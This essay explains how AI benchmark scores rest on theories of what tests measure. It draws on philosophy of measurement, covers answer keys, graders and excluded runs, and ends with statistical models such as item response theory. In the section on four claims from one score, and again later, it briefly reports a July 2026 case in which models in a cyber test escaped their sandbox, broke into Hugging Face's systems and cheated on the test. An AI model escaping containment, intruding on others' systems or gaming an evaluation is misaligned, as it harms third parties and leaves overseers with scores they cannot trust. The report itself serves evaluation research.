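# How AI Capability Scores Depend on Theories of What a Test Measures

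## Scores, capabilities and the idea that evidence depends on theory

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks, called test items, and a rule for marking the responses. On a multiple-choice benchmark, each item consists of a question, a few options and an entry in an answer key, and the score is the share of items on which the model's choice matches the key. Other benchmarks require a working computer program, a written plan or a long series of actions on a computer. Their marking rules are more elaborate, but they also usually produce a numerical score.

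People usually use test scores to learn about a capability, something the model can do beyond the items on the test. In older kinds of machine learning, scores were closely tied to capabilities. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. It is capable to the extent that, among the patients on whom doctors will use it, it finds the disease when it is present and raises no false alarm when it is absent. The choice of metric follows from that. A general-purpose language model has no single task of this kind. One question in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general understanding and reasoning, may require factual recall, command of language and several sorts of reasoning at once, so a higher score does not show which of these has improved.

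A score also depends on the set-up as much as on the model. The same model can score quite differently depending on the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to try to bring out its best performance, a process they call elicitation.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), classifies a skill as dangerous, rather than just impressive, when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that writes fluent propaganda does little for a propagandist who has no audience, and a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide the centrifuges needed to do it. So an evaluator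 has to specify an outcome, an actor and the resources that actor already has before any test result can count as evidence of danger.

The results of such tests now affect whether and how a company releases a model. Several large developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which the company requires added safeguards such as tighter security around the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's framework in which the company listed some worrying capabilities and admitted that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". Developers revise these documents, so later versions may not include this passage. It is still difficult to apply a threshold, because the threshold is defined by capability and someone has to infer that capability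 from a test score. A company may release a model with too few safeguards if it infers too little from the score, or hold back a harmless and useful model if it infers too much.

Official guidance so far offers limited help with that step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited comments on a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, issued a best-practice document for evaluators that excludes interpreting results from its scope.

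### What a thermometer shows

Philosophers of science find the same gap between a reading and what it measures in other instruments. Suppose a nurse takes a mercury thermometer from a patient's mouth and writes down "38". To interpret that number as a temperature of 38 degrees Celsius, someone has to make assumptions about how it was produced: that the scale is Celsius, that the thermometer stayed in long enough, that the patient had not just drunk hot tea, that the maker put the marks in the right places, and that mercury expands regularly enough with heat for the height of the column to indicate temperature.

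The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out that some of these assumptions would undermine the use of the reading if they were false, whether or not the investigator, here the nurse, was aware of them. Evidence of this sort is theory-laden, meaning that its meaning or use depends on theoretical assumptions, stated or unstated. "Theory" here includes the assumption about the tea as well as the physics of expanding metals.

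The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* distinguishes readings from measurement outcomes. A reading, or indication, is a property of the instrument after the measuring process ends, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a multiple-choice questionnaire. A measurement outcome is a claim about the object being measured, usually with a unit and an estimate of uncertainty. For example, an outcome might be that an object's mass is 20 grams, give or take 1, with a probability of 68%. The two are easy to confuse because the same number may express both. Inferring an outcome from a reading requires a model of the measuring process, so two people with different models can infer different outcomes from the same reading, even if both read the instrument correctly.

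In the eighteenth century, the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier interpreted the same test for gases differently. In the test, which Priestley taught Lavoisier, the experimenter runs a gas into an upturned tube of water, adds nitric oxide and notes how far the water level moves. Priestley took the change as a sign of how much phlogiston the gas contained, phlogiston being the substance he thought burning bodies release. Lavoisier gave up phlogiston and came to take the change as a sign of free oxygen, though he went on reporting the same water levels as Priestley.

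### Perception, meaning and measured value

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave an example in 1906 of how evidence depends on theory. A visitor to a laboratory sees an iron bar swinging and a mirror on it casting a spot of light along a scale. Asked what he is doing, the experimenter says he is measuring the electrical resistance of some coils, and does not mention the bar. To understand the connection, the visitor would have to take a course in electricity. Norwood Russell Hanson quoted the passage in *Patterns of Discovery* (1965, first published in 1958) and supplied the term, writing that seeing is in a sense a "theory-laden" undertaking. In the same period, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend went further and questioned whether observation can settle a dispute between rival theories at all. "Theory-ladenness" has since covered several different ideas, and it is useful to distinguish three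 of them when discussing test scores.

Perceptual theory-ladenness concerns what an observer sees. Hanson imagined Johannes Kepler, who held that the earth moves, and Tycho Brahe, who held that it stands still, watching the dawn from a hill. He thought that they see the same thing in one sense, but not in a more illuminating sense, since Tycho sees the sun begin its journey and Kepler sees the horizon turn away from it. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, objects that the two men receive the same stimulus and conceive of it differently, and that the puzzle comes from using "see" for both receiving and conceiving. There is still experimental evidence that expectation affects what people report. When the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, people reported the normal red card. They described the trick cards correctly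 only after repeated showings.

Semantic theory-ladenness concerns what the words of a report mean. Feyerabend held that an observation sentence gets its meaning from the theories connected to it. On that view, a physicist who thinks heat is a fluid and one who thinks it is the motion of particles can both write "temperature" and mean different things. A milder version applies even without a change in scientific theory. A doctor who examines a feverish patient with a rash can report red spots, measles symptoms, or a case of measles. The patient looks the same under all three descriptions, but "measles" commits the doctor to a cause.

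Measurement-outcome theory-ladenness concerns the value people infer from an instrument's reading, as in the thermometer and water tube examples. People may agree on the reading, and even on what the words mean, but still disagree about the value because they disagree about how the instrument works or what disturbed it.

The perceptual form hardly matters for a multiple-choice score, because a short program compares the model's letter with the key, and people will see the same count in the log whatever theory they hold. It matters more when a human grader has to judge an essay. The semantic form matters a great deal. "The model chose option C" and "the model diagnosed the contamination" can describe the same event, but "diagnosed" implies a view of how the model came to choose C. The measurement-outcome form also matters a great deal, because the log records how many answers matched the key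 but not how much ability those matches represent.

Evidence that depends on theory can still be good evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on measurement, philosophers now largely take for granted that a measurement needs some theory behind it to be evidence of anything, although the worry about circularity, that a theory might be used to support itself, needs an answer.

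### One score, four claims

Suppose that a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting, once each. A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong, say a cell culture that keeps dying, and offers several possible causes. On 62 of the questions the model's answer matches the key. Someone who wants to report this could make any of four claims:

1. 62 of the model's 100 answers matched the key.
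2. The model would get about 62% of similar questions right.
3. The model has laboratory troubleshooting skill.
4. The model could materially help a novice cause harm.

The bare count assumes only that the program logged the answers properly and compared each with the right line of the key. Because it is a claim about matches, it would be true even if the key had errors or the model had got hold of it. On July 21, 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of cyber skills had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. CSIS recounts that they then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Matches obtained this way still count as matches, but they are a poor guide to how a model would do on questions whose answers it could not steal.

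To forecast the model's results on similar questions, we have to assume that the 100 questions represent a larger population. If they were drawn at random from that population, and success on one question is independent of success on another, elementary statistics gives an estimate of 62%, plus or minus about ten points. In its report AI 800-3, NIST calls a model's accuracy over such a population "generalized accuracy", to distinguish it from accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. NIST estimates generalized accuracy with an explicit statistical model, which it tried out on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

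But benchmark writers seldom choose their questions at random. Jo and Wilson note that each question is normally written by hand in only one phrasing, while models are sensitive to rephrasing. A model might do well on the 100 questions as written and worse on the same questions reworded.

The word "similar" raises another problem, which Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a made-up predicate that applies to emeralds examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to emeralds first examined after it if they are blue. Both descriptions fit the emeralds examined so far equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. A set of marked answers has the same problem, even with ordinary descriptions.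 The 62 matches fit "answers troubleshooting questions", but they also fit "answers troubleshooting questions when someone supplies the options" and "answers questions that read like the standard textbooks". A hundred more questions from the same writers in the same format might not distinguish between these descriptions, whereas one question without options would immediately distinguish between some of them.

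The forecast could be accurate even if the model had only memorized a lot of laboratory lore or was good at ruling out implausible options. Saying that the model has troubleshooting skill goes further. It names a construct, the attribute the test is meant to measure, and relies on a construct theory, which is a set of assumptions about what the skill is, how it shows in behaviour and how the questions draw on it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales on this point, because a benchmark measures something abstract, and only indirectly. Troubleshooting might include, for example, noticing without a prompt that an experiment has gone wrong, or choosing which check to run first. Someone who thinks these are central to the skill will say that the test missed it, while someone who thinks they follow from knowing which faults have which causes will say that the test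 sampled it fairly well. The two can agree on every mark and on the forecast, and still disagree about what gives the term "troubleshooting skill" its meaning.

Even a crude theory of how the model produced its answers changes the estimate drawn from its score. Suppose every question has four options and the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Then 62 matches are about what one would expect if it knows 49 answers and guesses right on 13 of the other 51. If it instead always picks the option its knowledge favours, there is no reason to subtract the 13. The reading is 62 in both cases, but the measurement outcome, the number of questions on which the model had real knowledge to go on, is 49 in the first and may be 62 or more in the second. Elicitation can also raise the estimate, if a better prompt or more time would have brought out ability that the single run did not. For reasons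 like these, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, treats validity as a property of the interpretation someone attaches to the scores, not of the test alone.

The claim about harm depends on people and conditions outside the test, which a score on 100 questions does not measure. It needs a threat model, meaning an explicit account of who could cause the harm, by which steps, and where the AI model would help. It also needs an estimate of uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than the same people do with their other tools alone, because a novice with a search engine may already have most of what the model offers. The model also has to help when the novice asks, and the novice has to have the materials and manual skill to use that help.

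CSIS reports two findings that show how much can depend on the theory of what a test measures. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. Those models are well over a year old, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that there was none. Still, the trial detected no gain in laboratory work to match the large gain in writing protocols, and anyone who had inferred a laboratory gain from the written protocols would have done so without evidence.

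Each claim in the list takes more assumptions to reach from the 62 matches than the one before it, but the later claims do not logically imply the earlier ones. A model with poor marks on multiple-choice questions might still give a novice the one missing hint, and a highly skilled model might add nothing to what a good library offers. Theorists of educational testing have long laid out score interpretations as steps that each need further assumptions. *Theory Trace Card* (2026), which deals with tests of social abilities in language models, adopts a version from Michael Kane in which scoring establishes what the metric captures, generalization what domain the test represents, and extrapolation what real-world behaviour the score predicts.

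Reynolds shows that two well-supported inferences can fail to form a sound argument when combined, because the first ends with a claim about one thing and the second starts from a claim about another. For example, one team might establish that a bare language model has troubleshooting skill, while another finds that novices do better in the laboratory with a commercial assistant that runs on the same model, searches the web and declines some requests. Both results may be sound. But the novices' improvement might be due entirely to the web search rather than the model's troubleshooting skill, and neither study would reveal this.

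Reynolds's example of an unsupported link comes from law. Vendors advertised AI legal research tools as free of hallucinations (fabricated facts or citations) because the tools were designed to base their answers on retrieved documents. A later evaluation tested the tools directly and found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

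## How much of a score can be stated without interpretation

Of the claims about the troubleshooting test, the count of 62 matches is the one that people with very different views of AI could most easily agree on, since they can all open the log and count. But getting from the model's output to that count took several steps, and at each step someone had to decide what to keep, what to compare and what to ignore. Philosophers of science have long asked whether any evidence is free of such decisions, and their answers apply fairly directly to test scores.

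### Looking for a neutral report

The logical empiricists, a group of mostly German-speaking philosophers active from the 1920s, wanted to test theories against reports that anybody could check. Carl Hempel, a member of the group, gave the example of a pointer lining up with a numbered mark on an instrument's dial. Their reasons were political as well as philosophical. Some Nazis held that Jews and "Aryans" think in fundamentally different ways, and that German students therefore should not have to learn Einstein's physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the empiricists answered that ethnicity and culture have no bearing on what an observation report shows about a theory.

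It proved hard to say which reports qualify. A physicist will say she observes a temperature, while a philosopher may insist that she observes only the top of a mercury column. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), Rudolf Carnap, another logical empiricist, thought neither was misusing the word "observe", because direct perception changes gradually into very indirect methods, with no sharp line between them.

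In lectures from 1965 onwards, Hempel held that the facts a theory has to account for need only be statable in a vocabulary that people understood before the theory, even if that vocabulary isn't observational. His example was Niels Bohr's theory of the hydrogen atom, which gives a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Physicists can't see these wavelengths directly, but they can work them out using optics without relying on Bohr's theory, so they can use them to test it. Lutz (2024) argues in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel exaggerated how new this view was, since his 1958 paper had already asked only for "antecedently understood" terms and had not insisted that they be observational.

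Joseph Sneed turned the idea into a more exact test in 1971. A term is theoretical relative to a particular theory if every method of finding out what the term applies to relies on that theory. In classical mechanics, "force" is theoretical because a physicist has to use some law of the theory to find the force on a particle. "Distance" is not, because she can measure a distance without those laws. To apply the test, we imagine that the theory is false and ask whether we would still be justified in using the method. If the construct theory behind the troubleshooting questions were false, and they did not all draw on a single skill, we could still count matches with the key, but we would no longer be justified in reporting how much of the skill the model has.

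Scientists with rival theories can agree on measurements. Priestley and Lavoisier agreed on the water levels in the gas test and gave similar figures for how long mice survived and candles burned in closed jars. Priestley explained the survival and burning times by phlogiston and Lavoisier by oxygen, but neither needed a theory of combustion to record when a candle went out.

In *The Terminal Obsession*, Norton describes a general procedure, which he calls winding back, for finding such readings. When two theories compete, we retrace the measuring process until we reach a stage that we can describe without the terms of either. Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 experiment on the speed of light in flowing water is a good example. If the water flows at speed *v* in the direction of the light, and *n* is the water's refractive index, the flow adds only *v*(1 − 1/*n*²) to the speed of the light, a little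 under half of *v*. Fizeau thought the moving water partly drags the ether, the medium in which physicists then supposed light to travel. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, the same result follows from the rule for combining speeds, without any ether. But *n* comes from measurements of refraction, *v* from the volume of water delivered in a given time, and the speed of the light from a shift in a pattern of bright and dark fringes. Both theories can use the result because none of these measurements depends on either theory.

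### Data, phenomena and selection

Bogen and Woodward (1988) argue in *Saving the Phenomena* that philosophers had been too concerned with observation. They distinguish data, the individual records that an investigation produces, from phenomena, the stable facts that theories try to explain. The melting point of lead, about 327 degrees Celsius, is a phenomenon. The data are thermometer readings, which vary with the purity of the sample, how well the thermometer works and how quickly the observer notices that the lead is melting. A theory of molecular structure may explain the melting point, but it could not explain why one particular reading came out as it did.

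Marks on test items are data in this sense. A theory of how language models reason would have to explain a stable pattern, such as the model doing much worse whenever the answer options are missing. It need not explain why the model missed question 17 on one occasion, since the cause may have been a random choice of words early in its answer. Rival theorists can usually share the marks partly because none of them has to derive individual marks from a theory. Whether a score counts as data or as a phenomenon can depend on the question, though. The philosopher Apel proposes that phenomena are states of affairs that play certain roles in scientific practice. On that view, the same score might be data for someone estimating a skill and a phenomenon for someone trying to explain why the model scores 62 every time.

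Duhem was less willing to separate the record from the theory. He distinguished practical facts, which anyone in the laboratory could describe, from the theoretical facts that a physicist puts in their place. In his example of the swinging bar, the moving spot of light is a practical fact, and the electrical resistance of the coils is a theoretical one. The two do not correspond one to one, because slightly different resistances would move the spot by amounts that nobody could tell apart. A physicist who reported only the spot of light would tell other physicists nothing about electricity. In a 1913 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he wrote that in physics it "becomes impossible to express fact in isolation from theory".

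Duhem meant this only for physics, and he distanced himself from friends who extended it to history and theology. He wrote that where mathematical theory has not yet introduced its symbols, comparing a theory's consequences with the facts "is subject to very simple rules". The log of a multiple-choice test is closer to that case, since seeing that the model wrote "C" requires no theory of reasoning. His description of physics fits better once someone replaces the letters with a quantity called ability, which is defined only within a theory.

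Bas van Fraassen's distinction between observable things and their appearances suggests a limit on what a shared reading covers. By appearances he meant how things show up in a particular measurement. Seen from the earth, Mars sometimes moves backwards against the stars. Every careful observer on earth will record this, whatever they think about astronomy, but Mars never reverses its course around the sun. The 62 matches are an appearance of this kind. They show how the model performed with one prompt, one set of options and one time limit, and agreement about the number does not establish how the model would perform under other conditions.

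Helen Longino's objection starts earlier, with the choice of what to record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that even data in their original state are "not free from researchers' value- and theory-laden selection and organization". For example, the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider can't keep a record of every collision, so automatic filters discard nearly all of them within moments. Physicists designed those filters around what they already knew and what they hoped to find. Thomas Kuhn imagined an Aristotelian and Galileo each watching a stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian would measure the stone's weight, the height to which someone had raised it and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo would measure the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing. Each could accept all of the other's measurements, but they would have collected different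 data.

A reading can be neutral between the theories in dispute without being free of all theory. Duhem's argument does not rule this out, because Fizeau's result depends on plenty of physics but presupposes neither the ether nor relativity. However, a reading is neutral only relative to a particular dispute. Hydrogen's wavelengths are neutral between rival theories of the atom but not between rival theories of optics. Longino's point also still holds, because a set of readings can be one-sided even when each reading is neutral, and stripping away interpretation recovers only what somebody recorded.

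A neutral description of a reading doesn't guarantee that the reading is sound. In 1926 the physicist Dayton Miller repeated a famous experiment that had failed to detect any motion of the earth through the ether, and he reported that the fringes in his instrument did shift. Supporters and critics of relativity agreed on what he was reporting and that it would count against relativity if it was right. Einstein suspected that uneven temperature across the apparatus had caused the shift. Everyone could see from the neutral description where they disagreed, though it didn't settle the matter.

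### Logs, extracted answers and keys

An AI test starts with the logged output. Anyone who treats the log as a record of what the model did assumes that the evaluators ran the version they name, that every question reached the model intact, and that the software saved each response in full instead of cutting it off at a length limit. The developer might dispute any of these assumptions, for instance by saying that the evaluators tested an out-of-date version. People can settle such disputes by checking the software, without deciding what troubleshooting skill is.

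Longino's objection applies to what the log leaves out. If the evaluators saved only the letter of the model's final answer, nobody can later check whether the model first identified a question as ambiguous, or in what order it went through the possible causes. The log would be accurate but of little use to someone who thinks that choosing the right first check is central to troubleshooting.

Next, a program has to extract an answer from the response. Models often write prose where the evaluator wanted a letter, such as "contamination is most likely, though a faulty incubator would also fit". One program searches for a letter after the word "answer" and records a failure if it finds none. Another accepts the wording of an option in place of its letter. If six of the model's 38 unmatched responses name the cause in the answer key without giving its letter, the first program reports 62 matches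 and the second reports 68.

The choice between the two programs is partly theoretical. Someone who wants to know whether the model can find faults will prefer the lenient program, because it counts correct diagnoses even when they are in the wrong format. Someone who plans to connect the model to laboratory software that accepts only a letter has reason to prefer the strict one. Both can accept that the model had 62 matches under the strict rule and 68 under the lenient one, if the report states the rule.

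Comparing the extracted letter with the key is mechanical, but writing the key required an expert to judge that contamination, rather than an exhausted growth medium, best explains the dying cells. Anyone who calls a match "correct" assumes that the expert was right and that the question has exactly one right answer.

Experts do make mistakes in test questions and answer keys. MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) checked 5,700 of them by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain an error. Some had the wrong answer in the key, while others were unclear, had several right answers or had none. The errors were very unevenly spread across subjects, and 57% of the virology questions checked contained errors.

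A similar rate of wrong keys would matter for the troubleshooting test. Suppose the key is wrong on six of the 100 questions, and each of those six has one right answer among its other options. If the model matched the key on all six, its score of 62 includes six wrong answers, and its true score is 56. If it matched the key on none of them, it may have been right on all six, so its true score could be as high as 68. A model that knew every right answer would score 94, and a reader might mistake the missing six points for a weakness.

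Specialists in the subject, here cell biologists, are best placed to dispute an answer key. Their dispute is about cells, so two AI researchers who disagree over whether the model reasons could both accept the biologists' ruling and still disagree. The key is therefore neutral between the researchers, even when biologists contest it. It stops being neutral when a question asks for the "best next step", because an expert's choice may already express a theory of what good troubleshooting is.

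A match with the answer key also doesn't show how the model got the answer, so a mark earned by cheating, as in the July 2026 OpenAI case that CSIS describes, looks the same as any other.

### Graders

Many evaluations require written answers, which a program can't simply compare with a key. If the troubleshooting test had no options, a person or another model would have to read each explanation and decide whether it deserved a mark. This layer involves much more interpretation than the earlier ones. One grader may give the mark to any answer that names the true cause, while another may withhold it if the model named the cause by luck or recommended a check that would have ruined the sample. These graders disagree about what the skill is, so they give different marks to the same answer.

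*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often graders agree on which of two models' answers to the same question is better. Excluding ties, two human graders picked the same answer 81% of the time, and GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with the human graders 85% of the time. Model graders also showed biases, including favouring an answer because of its position or length. Newer models may be better graders, but they can't remove disagreement between people about what makes an answer good.

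Astronomers had a similar problem with human observers. In the late eighteenth century, Britain's Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for recording stars crossing a line in the telescope 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did. Friedrich Bessel later showed that careful observers unintentionally differ in this way, by fairly constant amounts. As Norton relates in *The Terminal Obsession*, astronomers could at first measure only the gap between two observers, which they called the personal equation. To measure each observer's own error, they needed a device with artificial stars that crossed the line at known times, such as the one William Christie described in 1887.

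Evaluators can measure the gap between two graders just as easily, by giving both the same answers. It is harder to find an equivalent of the artificial stars, which would be answers whose quality is known independently of the graders. If a laboratory later traced the fault in the actual experiment, for instance, evaluators could check the graders' judgments of whether an answer named the true cause, but no device produces a true value for how well the answer was reasoned.

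A cruder check requires no true values. In the 1920s two laboratories disagreed about whether certain elements give off particles under bombardment. Assistants detected the particles by watching a screen for faint flashes. James Chadwick, from one laboratory, visited the other and secretly altered its equipment so that at times no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate as before, and both laboratories rejected the assistants' data. An evaluator could test a grader in a similar way, by secretly including fluent answers that name no cause among those to be marked. If these answers earn marks at the usual rate, the marks are worthless under any theory of troubleshooting.

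### Dropped runs and averages

Before calculating a score, evaluators often discard attempts that went wrong for reasons they consider irrelevant, such as a server crash. Suppose the 100 answers came from 110 attempts, and the evaluators discarded ten. The score is 62% without those ten. If they count as failures, it is 62 out of 110, or about 56%.

The evaluators' choice assumes that the model was not to blame. This is plausible if the electricity failed. It is much less clear for an AI agent that fills its own disk with files until the test machine stops, because keeping a long task under control may be part of the ability in question. Someone who thinks so will count the crash as a result, and someone who wants to measure only the model's knowledge of biology will call it an accident. (Refusals raise a separate problem, since a model that declines to answer may or may not know the answer.)

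Evaluators may also be tempted to look for faults mainly in runs with disappointing results. On April 16, 1912, Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron with oil drops, wrote "Publish" in his notebook beside the data for the second drop of the day. He then calculated the charge, found that it didn't fit his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he had left it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the lesson that experimenters need some reason for leaving data out beyond the data not matching what they expected. For an AI test, evaluators can meet that standard by writing the exclusion rule before they see any marks, or by having someone who doesn't know the marks apply it.

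The last step is averaging. The arithmetic is not in dispute, but an average may not be true of any of the items that went into it. Bogen and Woodward note that the mean of many thermometer readings is not a property of any single reading and need not equal one. Likewise, the model's 62% describes the whole set of questions, not any one question. The model might have matched the key on 45 of 50 questions about cell culture and 17 of 50 about purifying proteins. Someone who sees these as two separate skills will say that the average describes neither, while someone who believes in a single troubleshooting skill will want the combined figure.

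The mean of repeated measurements of lead's melting point is a good estimate only if certain assumptions about the errors hold, for example that they are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. Reporting 62% as the average of 100 marks requires no such assumptions, but they are needed when someone uses that average to estimate a quantity beyond those marks.

### What rivals can publish together

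Evaluators who disagree about what the model can do could still jointly publish its full outputs, the settings that produced them, the extraction rule, the extracted answers, the answer key, and the number of answers that match it. They could also publish the marks, as long as the report attributes them. Both graders can accept "Grader A gave 58 marks and grader B gave 66", but "the model gave 66 good answers" is true only if grader B is right. The evaluators could list all 110 attempts with the reason for each exclusion, even if they disagree about whether the ten excluded attempts should count. They could also include the average if they state which attempts it covers and how much weight each question has.

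People who interpret a test differently can therefore agree on a headline score of 62% only when it is reported with these details. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the extraction rule was strict or lenient, or whether the model got 62 right out of 100 or out of 110. The reader may then attribute to the model a difference that two evaluators created.

Records that keep the lower layers can also outlast their original purpose. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses on clay tablets to read omens, and modern researchers have used the same records to study why the earth's day is getting longer. The philosopher Nora Boyd describes this kind of reuse as "rewinding" a result to an earlier stage and processing it again under new assumptions. Someone who rejects an answer key or distrusts a grader can likewise replace it and re-mark the saved outputs. But they can't recover a chain of reasoning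 that the evaluators didn't save, or a response to a question that the evaluators didn't ask.

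## How a statistical model turns marks into a measure of capability

Most people who report 62 matches out of 100 also care about questions the AI model was never asked. To draw conclusions about those questions, they need a statistical model, which is a set of equations for how the marks came about, with unknown quantities that the marks help to estimate. The quantity an analysis aims to estimate is called its estimand. Two people can both report "62%" but have different estimands, in which case they should give different margins of error.

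### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full text of NIST's AI 800-3, treats benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed questions) and generalized accuracy as separate quantities to estimate.

Suppose the AI model always gives the same answer to the same question. If we run the troubleshooting test again, we get the same 62 matches, so its benchmark accuracy is 62%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because a different set of 100 questions could have produced a different score. If our questions are a random sample from a large population, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 4.9 points, and the usual 95% interval is 62% plus or minus 9.5 points.

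Suppose instead that the AI model has a 62% chance of success on every question, and its answers vary from run to run. The uncertainty then comes entirely from luck within each run. Ten runs of the test would cut the margin from 9.5 points to about 3 for both kinds of accuracy, whereas we would learn nothing new about the population from ten runs of the repetitive AI model. We can't tell from a single run which of the two models we have, since both can produce 62 matches.

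Real AI models fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *V* be the variance in the chance of success from one question to another, and let *W* be the average variance from run to run on the same question. With *n* questions and *m* runs of each, the variance of the average mark, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, is

(*V* + *W*/*m*) / *n*

For benchmark accuracy, *V* drops out because the questions are fixed. More runs reduce only the *W* part, so reducing the *V* part requires more questions.

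Many evaluators estimate the uncertainty in a score with a shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the marks by the square root of the number of questions. Keller and colleagues compared methods on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, the shortcut gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One then did better on these questions, but the evidence doesn't establish that it would do better on others like them.

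Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's capability together. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. They also showed differences that don't appear in an average score. The AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, results varied more from question to question but were fairly consistent when the same question was repeated. On the logic problems, results for the same question varied more. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would therefore help more on the logic problems, provided the right answer is usually the most common one.

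On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. NIST offers two possible explanations. People and AI models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong even for people. If the first explanation is right, the problem would extend beyond these labels to any analysis that uses human difficulty as a guide to difficulty for AI.

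### True scores and weighted questions

Generalized accuracy is still only a share of right answers. To turn it into an ability, we need a theory of how ability produces answers, and educational testing offers several. The oldest, classical test theory, dates from the early twentieth century:

*φ* = *θ* + *ε*

In classical test theory, the observed score *φ* is the sum of a true score *θ* and an error *ε*, which averages zero and is unrelated to *θ*. A student may be tired one day and lucky the next, but over many equivalent tests the errors cancel out. In practice, this theory justifies scoring a test by averaging all questions equally. Jo and Wilson point out that nearly all AI benchmarks use this theory implicitly.

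Its assumption about errors is a poor fit for language models, whose errors often have a consistent direction. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms to the equation for the score on question *i*:

*φᵢ* = *θᵢ* + *s*(*xᵢ*) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + … + *εᵢ*

Here *s* is the effect of the question's phrasing, *r* the effect of settings such as how randomly the AI model chooses words, and *g* the effect of context, such as the instructions before the question. Suppose the AI model scores 62%, but would score 58% with ordinary phrasing, because the troubleshooting questions share the style of a textbook it has seen often. Rewording the questions might reveal that four points come from the style, but rerunning the same questions never will.

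Item response theory drops the assumption that every question is equally informative. In its common form, the chance of a right answer is

*P*(correct) = σ(*aθ* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The AI model's ability is *θ*, and the question's difficulty is *b*. The discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A question with a large *a* separates strong AI models from weak ones well, but they do about equally well on a question whose *a* is near zero.

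Take four questions with *b* = 0, and two AI models that each get two of them right.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Total right | Estimated *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | | |
| AI model A | right | right | wrong | wrong | 2 | −0.86 |
| AI model B | wrong | wrong | right | right | 2 | +0.86 |

The estimate is the value of *θ* that makes the observed marks most probable. If we know the values of *a*, we can find it by adding up the *a* of each question answered correctly and choosing the *θ* at which the expected total equals that sum. B's total is 4. At *θ* = 0.86, an AI model has an 85% chance of answering each of the last two questions correctly and a 61% chance for each of the first two, so its expected total is 2 × 2 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.61, or about 4. A's total is 1, which gives an estimate of −0.86. If every question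 had *a* = 1, both totals would be 2 and both estimates would be 0.

Four questions are far too few for a real ranking, since each estimate has a standard error of about 0.9. But with more questions of the same kinds, the two AI models' estimates would still differ, while their scores under classical test theory would still be equal. The equations can't establish whether the first two questions are the ones that really require troubleshooting. A low *a* shows only that success on a question is weakly related to success on the rest. The question might be badly written, or it might test something the others miss.

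Analysts also have to estimate *a* and *b*, usually from the answers of a pool of AI models. Ability has no natural unit, so they choose a scale, for instance by setting the pool's average ability at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. On that scale, an estimate of +0.86 means 0.86 standard deviations above the pool's average, and it can change if the pool changes.

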